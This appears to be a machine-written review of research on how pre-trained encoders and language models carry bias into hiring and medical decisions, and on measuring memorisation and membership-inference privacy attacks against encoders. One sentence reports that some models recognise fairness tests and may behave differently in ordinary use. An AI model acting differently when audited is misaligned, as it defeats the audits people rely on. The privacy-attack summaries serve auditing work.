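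They next tried to correct the problem by adding squares at random to images of every class in the task data. This worked when the whole network could change, but some of the bias remained when only the last layer could.

A more realistic bias was harder to remove. Salman and colleagues pre-trained a network to tell old faces from young ones, using 10,000 faces in which 80% of the old people were men and 80% of the young people were women. They then adapted it to the same task with 10,000 different faces, split equally by age and sex. It was still more likely to classify men as old and women as young than a network trained on balanced faces from the start. This happened whether they froze the encoder or fine-tuned the whole network.

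Wang and Russakovsky attribute the disagreement with their results to frozen layers. That explains the yellow square but not the faces, where the bias survived fine-tuning of the whole network on more images than their experiments suggest are needed to remove it. Perhaps the bias survived partly because the network had already learned the age task, so fine-tuning changed the network less, but neither paper tests this.

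Salman and colleagues use a linear classifier to show how a bias can survive. Suppose a pre-trained classifier has weights w and gives an input x the probability σ(w·x), where σ is the function that turns a score into a probability. For an example with the label y, the gradient used to adjust w is

(σ(w·x) − y) · x

When a developer fine-tunes a linear classifier, each example changes the weights w by a multiple of its input x. If the inputs have 768 numbers and the developer has 200 examples, training can change w in at most 200 independent directions. It leaves w unchanged in the other 568 or more. If the pre-trained classifier is sensitive to a feature in one of those directions, it stays sensitive. A deep network is more complicated, but training doesn't correct its response to a feature that never appears in the task data either.

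A large dataset can have this problem too. Salman and colleagues found that ImageNet models associate yellow circles with tennis balls. They adapted such a model to CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures of animals and vehicles that has no tennis ball class. When they pasted yellow circles onto the test pictures, the model's predictions became heavily skewed, even if the whole network had been fine-tuned. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were hardly affected.

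For the employer, a hundred thousand past résumés might therefore correct an encoder's stereotypes about women but not its associations with a small minority who rarely applied.

### Do bias scores predict biased decisions?

An employer who chooses the encoder with the lowest bias score will not necessarily get the least biased decisions. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared WEAT scores with two measures of downstream bias for several tasks and languages. They found positive correlations only in very restricted settings. In many other cases, there was no correlation or a negative one.

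Some of this was due to a mismatch in what the tests measured. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the downstream tests. The correlations became moderate to high on WinoBias, a set of sentences for testing gender bias in coreference resolution, but there was still little or no correlation for hate-speech detection. Systems using word vectors with a WEAT score of zero, meaning no measured bias, still had a gap of about 10 points on WinoBias.

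Using the same dataset to measure intrinsic and downstream bias can make the intrinsic measure look more predictive than it is. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reexamines an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with downstream bias when researchers computed both on the same dataset. When the intrinsic score came from WinoBias instead, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in downstream bias. An intrinsic score is less useful if it works only on data from the eventual task, because by then the developer could measure the decisions directly. Intrinsic tests can also disagree with each other, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes in its literature review.

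Ramos and colleagues looked for a correlation in more recent systems. From the 29 versions of CLIP they had audited, they chose ten with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to the same language model and trained the combined systems to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They calculated 28 correlations, covering different bias measures, tasks and protected attributes. None was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

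With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Ramos and colleagues had found that a model's overall bias score poorly predicts its bias on particular kinds of photographs, which would weaken any correlation.

They attribute this to the systems converging. With CLIP and the language model frozen, training changed only a small connecting network that translates CLIP's vectors into a form the language model can use. Since all ten connectors had to produce input for the same language model, their outputs became more alike. The average similarity between systems rose from 0.940 to 0.994.

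If so, choosing a less biased CLIP would make little difference in this kind of system. But all ten systems could have converged on the same bias, and comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal it.

### Models that receive only a prompt

Many organisations now use language models without training them further. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four such models on the 3,160 sentences of WinoBias. Each sentence contains two occupations and a pronoun, and the model has to identify which person the pronoun refers to. For each occupation, the researchers calculated the difference between how often the model chose it when the pronoun was "he" and how often it chose it when the pronoun was "she". They did this first using the model's ordinary next-word predictions, and then with a multiple-choice prompt.

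In every model, the biases before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or more across 40 occupations. On a question-answering test of other kinds of bias, the minimum correlation ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

These correlations measure whether the same occupations stay biased in the same direction, so they can stay high while the bias shrinks. A simple prompt reduced the average size of the bias from 22% to 10% in Llama 3 70B and from 37% to 28% in the smaller Llama 3 8B. Nearly all of the smaller model's improvement came from sentences with only one correct answer. On ambiguous sentences, it was as biased as before.

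Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes. They used the same sentences for both measurements, which probably raises the correlation, as *Choose Your Lenses* found for another measure. Still, prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it isn't surprising that its stereotypes remain. The four models are much weaker than current ones, and the most capable of them had the smallest bias, so newer models may do better on this test.

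Changing the prompt had inconsistent effects on bias. Two methods of prompting the model to reconsider its answer increased the bias of Llama 3 8B from 28% to 29% or 30%. A method that first replaces the occupations with neutral placeholders cut it to 6%. But with that method, the original pattern still correlated at 0.95 in Mistral and 0.93 in Falcon, two other models.

The researchers also tried telling the models the opposite of the stereotype, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. This reversed the pattern in three models but not in Falcon, where the correlation was still 0.87. Llama 3 8B still had an average bias of 18%, mostly in the opposite direction.

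### How far the conditions explain the results

| Use of the pre-trained model | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on biased task data | Steed and colleagues edited the word vectors or skipped pre-training | Little change for biographies, some for toxic comments |
| Fine-tuned on data that omit the groups | Steed and colleagues removed comments that name them | Pattern of bias survived only with pre-training |
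| Fine-tuned on a similar task after a repair | Jin and colleagues penalised reliance on group names | Fewer false alarms on most tests |
| Fine-tuned on identical data after partisan pre-training | Feng and colleagues added left- or right-leaning text | Small differences between target groups |
| Fine-tuned on 1,024 faces | Wang and Russakovsky started from a gendered model | More bias for 4 of 11 attributes; more or fairer data corrected it |
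| Frozen, with balanced task data | Salman and colleagues planted a square or an age–sex link | Both biases partly survived |
| Fine-tuned on balanced task data | Salman and colleagues used the same two biases | Square's effect removed; age–sex link survived |
| Frozen, with a trained connector | Ramos and colleagues compared ten versions of CLIP | No significant correlation |
| Prompted | Sivakumar and colleagues compared 40 occupations | Correlation of at least 0.94, though the bias often shrank |

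Most of these results are compatible. A pre-trained bias tends to survive fine-tuning when it helps the model fit the task data or when those data contain no counterexamples. It tends to fade when fine-tuning can update the whole model and the data include enough counterexamples. The age–sex result of Salman and colleagues is the main exception.

Freezing an encoder preserves what it learned, but doesn't always make the system more biased or preserve the benefit of a repair. Jin and colleagues froze their repaired encoders before the final training stage. This reduced false alarms in one case but increased them considerably in two others, and the Stormfront classifier's accuracy on harmless New York Times sentences fell from 81% to 65%. They suggest that a classifier on a frozen encoder has fewer features to use and so relies on simple, misleading cues.

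The results for CLIP and for prompting seem to conflict mainly because one set compares models and the other compares occupations within a model. Suppose ten models all associate nurses with women and engineers with men. Within each model, the occupations that are most biased before adaptation will probably be the most biased afterwards, so the correlation across occupations will be high. But the model with the strongest stereotypes before adaptation needn't have the strongest afterwards, so the correlation across models could be zero. An employer choosing between encoders needs the comparison across models, where the evidence of transfer is weak. Once the employer has a model, though, its stereotypes about occupations can help show which applicants it is likely to treat unfairly.

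None of these experiments exactly reproduces the employer's system, which combines a frozen text encoder with a classifier trained on past hiring decisions. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys came closer with their synthetic CVs, but they trained on deliberately biased scores, so we can't tell from their results how much the encoder's own stereotypes widened the gap they found.

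## What has been measured in hiring and medicine?

The main studies of hiring and medicine test systems that researchers built or simulated, not products in everyday use. Their tasks are closer to real decisions than those in the controlled transfer experiments, but the researchers control fewer conditions, so a gap between groups can have several explanations. The system may use a person's sex, race or age as a shortcut, the groups may really differ, or the data may be poorer or the labels wrong more often for one group.

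### Predicting occupations from biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues built the Bias in Bios dataset from 397,340 English biographies in Common Crawl. Each biography begins with a sentence like "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". A classifier receives the rest of the biography and predicts which of 28 occupations the person has. The researchers represented the biographies in three ways. The first was a list of the words in each biography, which involves no pre-training. The other two used pre-trained word vectors, either averaged or as the starting point for a neural network.

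The classifier that used word lists recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it correctly identified. Across the 28 occupations, the true-positive gap correlated with women's share of the occupation at 0.85 for word lists, 0.86 for word vectors and 0.82 for the network. Deleting first names, pronouns and titles narrowed the gaps and hardly affected accuracy, but the correlations were still between 0.71 and 0.74.

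Part of the gap arises because the classifiers use gender to predict occupation. The researchers removed first names from each biography and swapped the other gender words, so that "she" became "he", but changed nothing else. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with word lists, 12.2% with averaged word vectors and 4.6% with the network. Of the female rappers whom the word-list classifier labelled correctly only after the swap, it had originally labelled 14.7% as "model".

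Real differences between men and women may explain some of the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that men and women in the same occupation may have different specialisms or describe themselves differently. Label error is a less likely cause, because the occupation comes from the first sentence of the biography and not from a recruiter's judgment.

### Ranking and scoring résumés

Employers can rank résumés with software that embeds the job description and every résumé with the same encoder, then puts the résumés whose vectors are closest to the job's at the top. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) simulated this in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* and found that the encoders favoured names associated with white people over names associated with Black people, and men's names over women's, more often than the reverse. This kind of ranking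 uses no records of past hiring, so a preference for certain names must come from the encoder's own training.

Newer audits mostly prompt a language model to judge each applicant. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of simulated résumés, with one Black and one white applicant in each pair, and compared how often the model would call back applicants of each race. It also compared men with women, using 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models.

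An audit of this size can detect very small gaps. If a model treats 5% of the pairs differently, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points. However, gaps in different jobs can cancel out and leave an average of zero. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* found that some current models recognise fairness tests. These models may behave differently in ordinary use.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also scored résumés with no name on them. One model, Gemini-fast, scored an underqualified résumé lower when it had a name, whether the name suggested a man or a woman, and whether it suggested a Black, Hispanic or white applicant. Claude-fast scored a well-qualified human resources résumé higher with a man's or a woman's name than with no name, while DeepSeek-fast raised the score only for women's names. An audit that compared only résumés with names could have missed the effects in Gemini-fast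 and Claude-fast.

When two résumés differ only in the name, real differences between applicants can't explain a gap in their results. But audits that compare such résumés don't test the rest of an employer's system, such as how it filters applicants or learns from recruiters' choices. Evidence about products in use may come from the courts instead. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* cites a Reuters report from June 2026 that the software company Workday must face a lawsuit in California over alleged bias in its screening tools.

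### Recognising race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. The networks had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images, and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists generally assume that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, reported that three experienced radiologists who looked at 480 chest X-rays did only slightly better than chance at identifying race.

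Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out what the networks were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build with 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, made little difference. In most cases, the networks predicted race almost as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole image.

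The result may not apply to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tried the same with ultrasound videos of the heart. Its models predicted age and sex well, but predicted race less accurately and did not perform well across institutions. Their race predictions seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, which showed that the images contain information about race but not that a diagnostic model uses it. They also made no new measurements of gaps in diagnosis. Their conclusion that models appear to use race to produce different outcomes therefore goes beyond their experiments.

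### Missed diagnoses and shortcuts

Yang and colleagues looked for such gaps in CheXzero, a version of CLIP trained further on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports from a Boston hospital. Like CLIP, CheXzero can classify an image without labelled examples by matching it with sentences, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". On the Boston images, it wrongly classified women, Black patients and adults under 40 as healthy more often than other patients. The rates of this error for women under 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points.

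CheXzero also had larger gaps between groups than three radiologists did on 666 X-rays from Stanford. With so few images, some of the groups must have been small. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, are implausible for a sample of this size, and the calculation probably counted repeated resamples of the same images as new data.

A probe predicted from CheXzero's features whether a patient was Black with an AUROC of 0.78, and the researchers suggest that such information might drive the missed diagnoses. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, supports this idea. It tested thousands of diagnostic networks trained for the study and found that those whose features encoded more demographic information had larger gaps in error rates between demographic groups. The correlation between the amount encoded and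 the size of the gap was 0.71 for race and missed fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age and wrongly finding a patient healthy.

Two newer studies found no such link. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, subtracted everything that a linear model could predict about one attribute from the embeddings of six encoders, then retrained the diagnostic classifier:

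| Attribute | How well a probe predicts it (AUROC) | Loss in diagnostic AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The classifiers barely used the linear information about sex and race, although a probe could easily detect it. A nonlinear probe could still predict both after this linear information was removed, so a more flexible classifier might have used what was left.

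In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. Race was harder to predict from its early layers than from its later ones (AUROC of about 0.87, compared with 0.95). Yet classifiers built on the early layers had some of the largest differences in accuracy between groups.

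The studies may disagree because they measure different things. In their 2024 study, Yang and colleagues counted errors at a fixed threshold, the score above which a model reports a disease. Kim and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues used AUROC, which uses no fixed threshold and depends only on how a model ranks patients.

### Prevalence and the shared threshold

A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still miss more disease in one of them. Suppose a disease affects 20% of one group and 10% of another, and one patient from each group has an X-ray showing a shadow that is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance of disease is 50% for the patient in the first group and 31% for the patient in the second. A model that can tell the groups apart and reports the disease when its chance is above 40% will flag only the first patient. It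 will miss more ill patients in the second group, but also raise fewer false alarms there. The model uses group membership as a shortcut, which is useful here because the disease really is more common in the first group.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained 117 simple classifiers on frozen features from nine public encoders to detect 13 findings in chest X-rays. Two hospitals, in Boston and at Stanford, had recorded patients' race. Within each hospital, no classifier had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups, but the false-positive rate differed significantly for 107 classifiers in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In Boston, the median difference was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, compared with 6 at Stanford.

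Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical classifier raised false alarms on 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays and 28% of white patients', and it detected 50% of actual findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients. Similarly, the groups that CheXzero wrongly called healthy more often were wrongly called ill less often. However, the racial differences in detection rates were not statistically significant within either hospital. The test for AUROC was also fairly insensitive, since a difference in Boston typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant.

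Random variation can also make groups look different. Kim and colleagues, also using the Boston data, report an average AUROC gap of 0.069 between the best and worst of four racial groups. Removing race and the heart conditions associated with it did not narrow the gap, which they report was related to how common the findings were in each group. But Lotfinia and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.046 in a similar comparison of their own, so much of the gap Kim and colleagues report may be due to chance, which removing race could not correct.

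### Image quality and labels

Differences between hospitals can look like differences between races. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from both hospitals, which had different proportions of each racial group, 40 of the 117 classifiers had a significant racial difference in AUROC, compared with none within either hospital. The angle of the X-ray and the patient's age also matter, but 88 classifiers still had a significant racial difference in false alarms when the researchers compared only patients with the same hospital, angle and age band.

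Label error is harder to rule out. Software produced most of the labels in these datasets by reading radiologists' reports. If radiologists overlook a disease more often in one group, the patients they miss will be labelled healthy, and a model that makes the same mistakes will appear accurate. CheXzero also had gaps on images that radiologists had labelled directly, so the software's mistakes can't fully explain the gaps, but radiologists' mistakes could still contribute.

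### Does removing the attribute close the gap?

Removal can work at the hospital where a model was developed. Yang and colleagues found that several methods closed a 20-point gap between age groups in the rate of missed enlarged hearts, with little change in AUROC. For some other diagnoses, fairer models gave scores that were less comparable between groups, so a score of 30% could mean a different risk for each group.

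Fairness also did not reliably carry over to new hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute studied, models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness at the original hospital had a weak positive relationship with fairness elsewhere. The models that encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals, which is some evidence for removing that information.

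*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) used LEACE to erase linear information about age, race and sex from frozen encoders' embeddings of the Stanford X-rays, then retrained the diagnostic classifiers. For each group, the table shows how much more often the classifiers called ill patients healthy than they did in the largest group for the same attribute.

| Group | BiomedCLIP, before / after | RAD-DINO, before / after |
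|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 / 5.4 points | 13.6 / 10.1 points |
| Aged 40 to 60 | 8.6 / 3.5 points | 6.9 / 5.1 points |
| Black patients | 9.5 / 4.4 points | 10.6 / 9.6 points |

Erasure narrowed the gaps for younger adults, but its effect on the racial gap is uncertain. For BiomedCLIP, the margin of error included no change. The gap for patients over 80 reversed, from 2.7 points in their favour to 3.5 points against them. A nonlinear probe could still predict patients' sex from the RAD-DINO embeddings almost perfectly, so the embeddings still contained that information.

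There is less evidence from pathology. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* studied a model that identifies a cancer's site from written pathology reports. Removing the features that the model shared with a race classifier changed its scores for white, Black and Asian patients by at most 1.1 percentage points. The model already made little use of race-related features, and the result is not evidence about encoders for tissue images.

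Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test this. A hospital can adjust thresholds or erase attributes without changing the encoder, which is useful for encoders like the one in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, which outsiders could use only through an interface that returned features.

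### When is it justified to use an attribute?

Hardt and colleagues proposed setting a separate threshold for each group to equalise error rates. When the groups are racial, this means using race to make the decision, so a fairness remedy may require the attribute that other remedies try to remove.

There can also be a clinical reason for a model to use demographics. In the CheXzero study, Yang and colleagues argue that demographics can help doctors choose between possible diagnoses, but may not directly cause most diseases, such as pneumonia or fractures. They conclude that whether a model should use demographics as stand-ins for causes depends on its clinical purpose. Age is a plausible example of a demographic that helps with diagnosis. When Kim and colleagues removed age, heart failure and an irregular heartbeat together, diagnostic AUROC fell by 0.026 and the gaps between age groups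 did not narrow.

Telling a model the patient's demographics has had mixed results. Adding them to CheXzero's prompts narrowed the gaps for some findings but not for pneumonia. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published cases, varying the stated race and sex. The study found ten significant differences in accuracy between groups with basic prompts, and none with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

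### Pre-training as the cause

Biased pre-training isn't necessary for a gap to appear. In Bias in Bios, the classifier that used word lists had almost the same correlation between gaps and gender imbalance as the one that used pre-trained vectors. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this more directly by pre-training 22 encoders on different versions of the Boston data and adding one with random weights:

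| Encoder | Median racial difference in false alarms, per 100 X-rays without the finding |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained on the original data | 8.9 |
| Pre-trained on equal numbers from each racial category | 9.6 |
| Pre-trained with reports that omit race, sex and age | 9.2 |
| Pre-trained with reports that state race, sex and age | 10.2 |
| Random weights, no pre-training | 9.3 |

All of these classifiers learned from the same labelled X-rays, which are probably the main source of the differences. The encoder with random weights is an imperfect comparison. A less accurate classifier needs a lower threshold to catch the same number of ill patients, which causes more false alarms in every group, so similar gaps could have different causes.

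Pre-training matters more when a system has no labelled examples to learn from. CheXzero's scores and the résumé rankings in Wilson and Caliskan's study depend entirely on what the encoders had already learned. Pre-trained vectors can also add gender information that is missing from the task data. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a network on biographies without the word "she", then tested it on biographies that included it. The network gave the word a large weight, which the researchers attribute to the pre-trained word vectors.

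Even so, training on disease labels isn't reliably fairer. CheXzero had smaller gaps than a label-trained network of similar accuracy on the Boston test images, but the label-trained network generally had smaller gaps on X-rays from other hospitals.

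## Can an encoder reveal whose data it was trained on?

A hospital that releases an encoder trained on its patients' X-rays or heart traces may also be releasing information about those patients. A language model that generates text can leak a training record by reproducing it, but an encoder only returns a list of numbers. An attacker has to give the encoder an input and work out from the numbers whether that input, or the rest of the record it came from, was in the training data.

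An encoder can reveal whose data it was trained on because it can memorize individual examples. An encoder trained to match two crops of the same photograph can succeed by learning what usually appears together, or by memorizing that photograph. Training often uses each photograph hundreds of times. Eventually a crop that shows only water may get a vector close to the vector for the swan next to it, although nothing in the crop suggests a swan.

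### The déjà vu test

Meehan and colleagues, who reconstructed the black swan mentioned earlier, devised a test to count such cases:

1. Divide the ImageNet photographs into three sets, A, B and X, with no photographs in common.
2. Train one encoder on A and another, in the same way, on B.
3. Take a photograph from A and cut out the largest piece of background that doesn't overlap the labelled object.
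4. Run this crop and all the photographs in X through encoder A, and find the photographs in X whose vectors are closest to the crop's.
5. Guess the missing object from the labels of those neighbours.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with encoder B, which has never seen the photograph.

If both guesses are right, the background probably suggested the object, as a basketball player suggests a basketball. If only encoder A's guess is right, encoder A either memorised the photograph or was right by chance.

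The researchers ran the test mainly on VICReg, a method that trains on images without labels. When they kept only the 1% of guesses on which the neighbours agreed most, encoder A was right nearly 95% of the time. After 1,000 epochs (passes over the training data), encoder A identified the object where encoder B failed in more than 15% of A's training photographs. Encoder B succeeded where A failed in fewer than 5%, which must be luck because B never trained on them. The difference suggests that encoder A had memorised at least 10% of its training set. It also retained some details finer than ImageNet's labels. The neighbours of one background crop were all European badgers and those of another were all American badgers, each matching the animal in the original photograph, although ImageNet has a single label for both.

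Longer training made memorisation much worse. The déjà vu score is the difference in accuracy between the two encoders on the 20% of photographs about which each is most confident. It rose from under 10 points after 250 epochs to over 30 after 1,000. Developers usually check for overfitting by training a linear classifier on the vectors and comparing its accuracy on training images and new ones. This train-test gap changed by only a few points over the same period. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 photographs more than halved the train-test gap but hardly affected the déjà vu score, so a developer relying on the usual check would have wrongly concluded that more data had reduced memorisation.

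The training method also matters. SimCLR had a déjà vu score of about 10 and Barlow Twins scored over 30, though classifiers built on the two were about equally accurate.

An attacker would need the exact pixels of a photograph's background, but not the rest of the photograph, to use this test, which must be rare. Meehan and colleagues acknowledge this and present the test as evidence of memorisation, not as a full account of the privacy risk.

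### Testing released models

Few outsiders can afford to train a second encoder on web-scale data. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) replaces encoder B with a cheaper model, such as an ordinary classifier trained to guess the object from the background. Let v be the photograph's background, t its object, and μ(t | v) the probability of that object given that background in the data as a whole. The encoder has memorised the photograph if its vector for v reveals t, but the object with the highest probability μ given v is not t.

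On average, the test that needs less compute gave similar results to the original. Publicly released encoders had memorised some photographs, but significantly fewer than similar encoders trained on part of the same data, so the 10% figure shouldn't be applied to models that people download. The lower-compute test can also overestimate memorisation, because a poor classifier will miss some correlations and the test will count them as memorisation.

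Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, extended the original test to image-caption models like CLIP. They found that these models retain individual objects from training images beyond what correlations would explain. According to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024), these include objects that the caption doesn't mention.

### Scores for individual records

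The déjà vu test needs labelled objects and a background to crop. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, propose a score called SSLMem that needs neither. Let f be an encoder trained with image x, and g one trained on the same data without it. Make two altered copies of the image, x′ and x″, and measure the distance d between their vectors in each encoder. The score is

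m(x) = average of d(g(x′), g(x″)) − average of d(f(x′), f(x″))

The averages cover many alterations and, ideally, many training runs. The score is high if f's vectors for the copies are much closer together than g's. Both encoders will give similar vectors to the copies of an easy image, so its score will be near zero even if f's vectors for them are identical.

Retraining without each image in turn would take far too much computation, so the researchers trained f and g on 40,000 shared CIFAR-10 images and gave each another 5,000 that the other didn't see. After the scores were rescaled to run from −1 to 1, images seen only by f scored 0.31 on average, and those seen by both scored zero. Images seen by neither should also have scored about zero but scored 0.10, so a small positive score isn't good evidence of memorisation. Unusual images had the highest scores.

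SSLMem and the déjà vu test can rank encoders differently. Masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn by filling in hidden patches of an image, had the lowest SSLMem scores of three methods on ImageNet but the highest rate of déjà vu memorisation. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues suggest that learning to fill in patches creates strong links between backgrounds and objects, which the déjà vu test detects.

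*Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) defines CLIPMem for models like CLIP. It compares a model trained on an image and its caption with a model trained without that pair. Each model's score is the similarity between the image and its caption, minus both the image's average similarity to unrelated captions and the caption's average similarity to unrelated images. CLIPMem is the first model's score minus the second's.

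Pairs with wrong captions scored highest, averaging 0.586 after the researchers shuffled the captions of 500 images, compared with 0.440 for correctly captioned pairs. This makes sense because no general pattern links a picture of a dog to a caption about a train, so the model can match them only by memorising the pair. The researchers conclude that the text encoder memorises more than the image encoder. They report SSLMem scores of 0.209 for the text encoder and 0.168 for the image encoder, but elsewhere give 0.209 as the image encoder's score, so the size of the difference is unclear.

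### Does memorisation make encoders better?

Wang, Kaleem and colleagues argue that encoders need some memorisation to perform well on new tasks. They removed the most memorised images, those with the highest SSLMem scores, from the training set and retrained the encoder. They then compared it with an encoder trained after the same number of random images had been removed. In several tests, removing memorised images reduced performance more. For example, they pre-trained an encoder on ImageNet and fine-tuned it to divide pictures into regions. Its score for matching the correct regions, out of 100, was 45.4 with all the pre-training images, 44.4 after they removed 20,000 random images and 43.8 after they removed the 20,000 most memorised. They also trained a linear classifier on the fine-tuned encoder's vectors to label ImageNet photographs, and its accuracy in the same three cases was 69.9%,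 67.6% and 66.5%.

The difference in ImageNet accuracy between removing memorised images and removing random ones is only about as large as the variation between training runs. The experiment also shows that the memorised images are useful, but not that memorising them is. Unusual images may teach the encoder about rare kinds of objects that the other images don't cover.

Reducing memorisation improved the image-caption models that Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues trained. Using five captions per image instead of one lowered the average CLIPMem from 0.438 to 0.423 and raised ImageNet accuracy from 63.1% to 64.9%. Adding a little random noise to the caption vectors during training also reduced memorisation and raised accuracy. Removing up to about 100 of the most memorised pairs improved accuracy too, but removing 800 left the model worse than removing the same number at random. They suggest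 that the most memorised pairs are mostly wrongly captioned, and that removing more starts to take out pairs that are merely unusual. However, the extra captions reduced memorisation only slightly, and most of these models were trained for 100 epochs on a small dataset.

### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker tries only to find out whether a person's record was in the training data. Membership can itself be sensitive, for example if every patient in the training set had heart failure.

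The attacker computes a score s(x) for a record x and declares it a member of the training set D if the score reaches a threshold τ. The attack then has two rates:

- true-positive rate (TPR) = P(s(x) ≥ τ | x in D)
- false-positive rate (FPR) = P(s(x) ≥ τ | x not in D)

Auditors often set the threshold τ so that the false-positive rate is 1% and report the true-positive rate, which would also be 1% if the attacker guessed at random. Average accuracy can be close to chance even when an attack identifies a few people with near certainty, if it does no better than guessing on the rest.

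Even a good true-positive rate means little unless we know what share of the candidates are members. Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 30% at a false-positive rate of 1%. If half of the candidates were in the training data, 97% of the people it flags are members, but if only one in 100 was, 23% are. Researchers typically test attacks on an even split of members and non-members, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do in *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*.

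An encoder's output has no obvious measure of confidence for an attacker to use. Like SSLMem, the EncoderMI attack compares the vectors of several altered copies of an image, which tend to be closer together if the encoder was trained on that image. Sun and colleagues use the length of the vector instead, which requires fewer queries. They tested three generations of the MoCo image encoder and found that the more advanced versions, which extracted better features, also leaked more about which images they were trained on.

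An attacker may not need the original record. In *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025) studied encoders trained on data from many people, with a separate small classifier for each person. The vectors of one person's samples tend to depend on each other more if the encoder trained on that person's data. The researchers could use this to infer whether someone had contributed, even from samples that were not in the training set, though having the original samples made the attack considerably stronger. The encoders in the study learned from labelled tasks, so the result may not carry over to text encoders trained on the web. If it does, a job applicant's new résumé might help reveal that her old one was in the corpus.

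### An audit of heart-trace encoders

*Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) tested encoders for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The researchers pre-trained four kinds of encoder separately on each of five public datasets. Two of them, SimCLR and TS2Vec, are contrastive, and the other two fill in hidden parts of the trace.

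The attack cuts each person's recording into ten-second windows and averages the encoder's vectors for those windows. It then measures how close the average is to the vectors of people already known to be in the training data. The table shows the share of training-set members it detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Training dataset | SimCLR | TS2Vec | Masked, convolutional | Masked, transformer |
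|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB (wearable monitors) | 100% | 100% | 57% | 29% |
| CHFDB (heart failure) | 100% | 100% | 43% | 14% |
| LTDB (long recordings) | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| MITDB (irregular heartbeats) | 35% | 30% | 17% | 13% |
| SHAREE (high blood pressure) | 26% | 28% | 15% | 6% |

Detection was perfect for the contrastive encoders in two small cohorts, but much weaker in MITDB and SHAREE, which are larger and more varied. Withholding the vectors might not protect patients. For the convolutional masked encoder on BUTQDB, an attacker who saw only how accurately the model filled in hidden parts of a trace could detect 67% of members, more than with the vectors.

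The perfect scores are probably based on very few people. The other percentages in the first two rows are all multiples of one seventh, which would fit test groups of seven members. The researchers used equal numbers of members and non-members, so there would also be only seven non-members, too few to measure a 1% false-positive rate.

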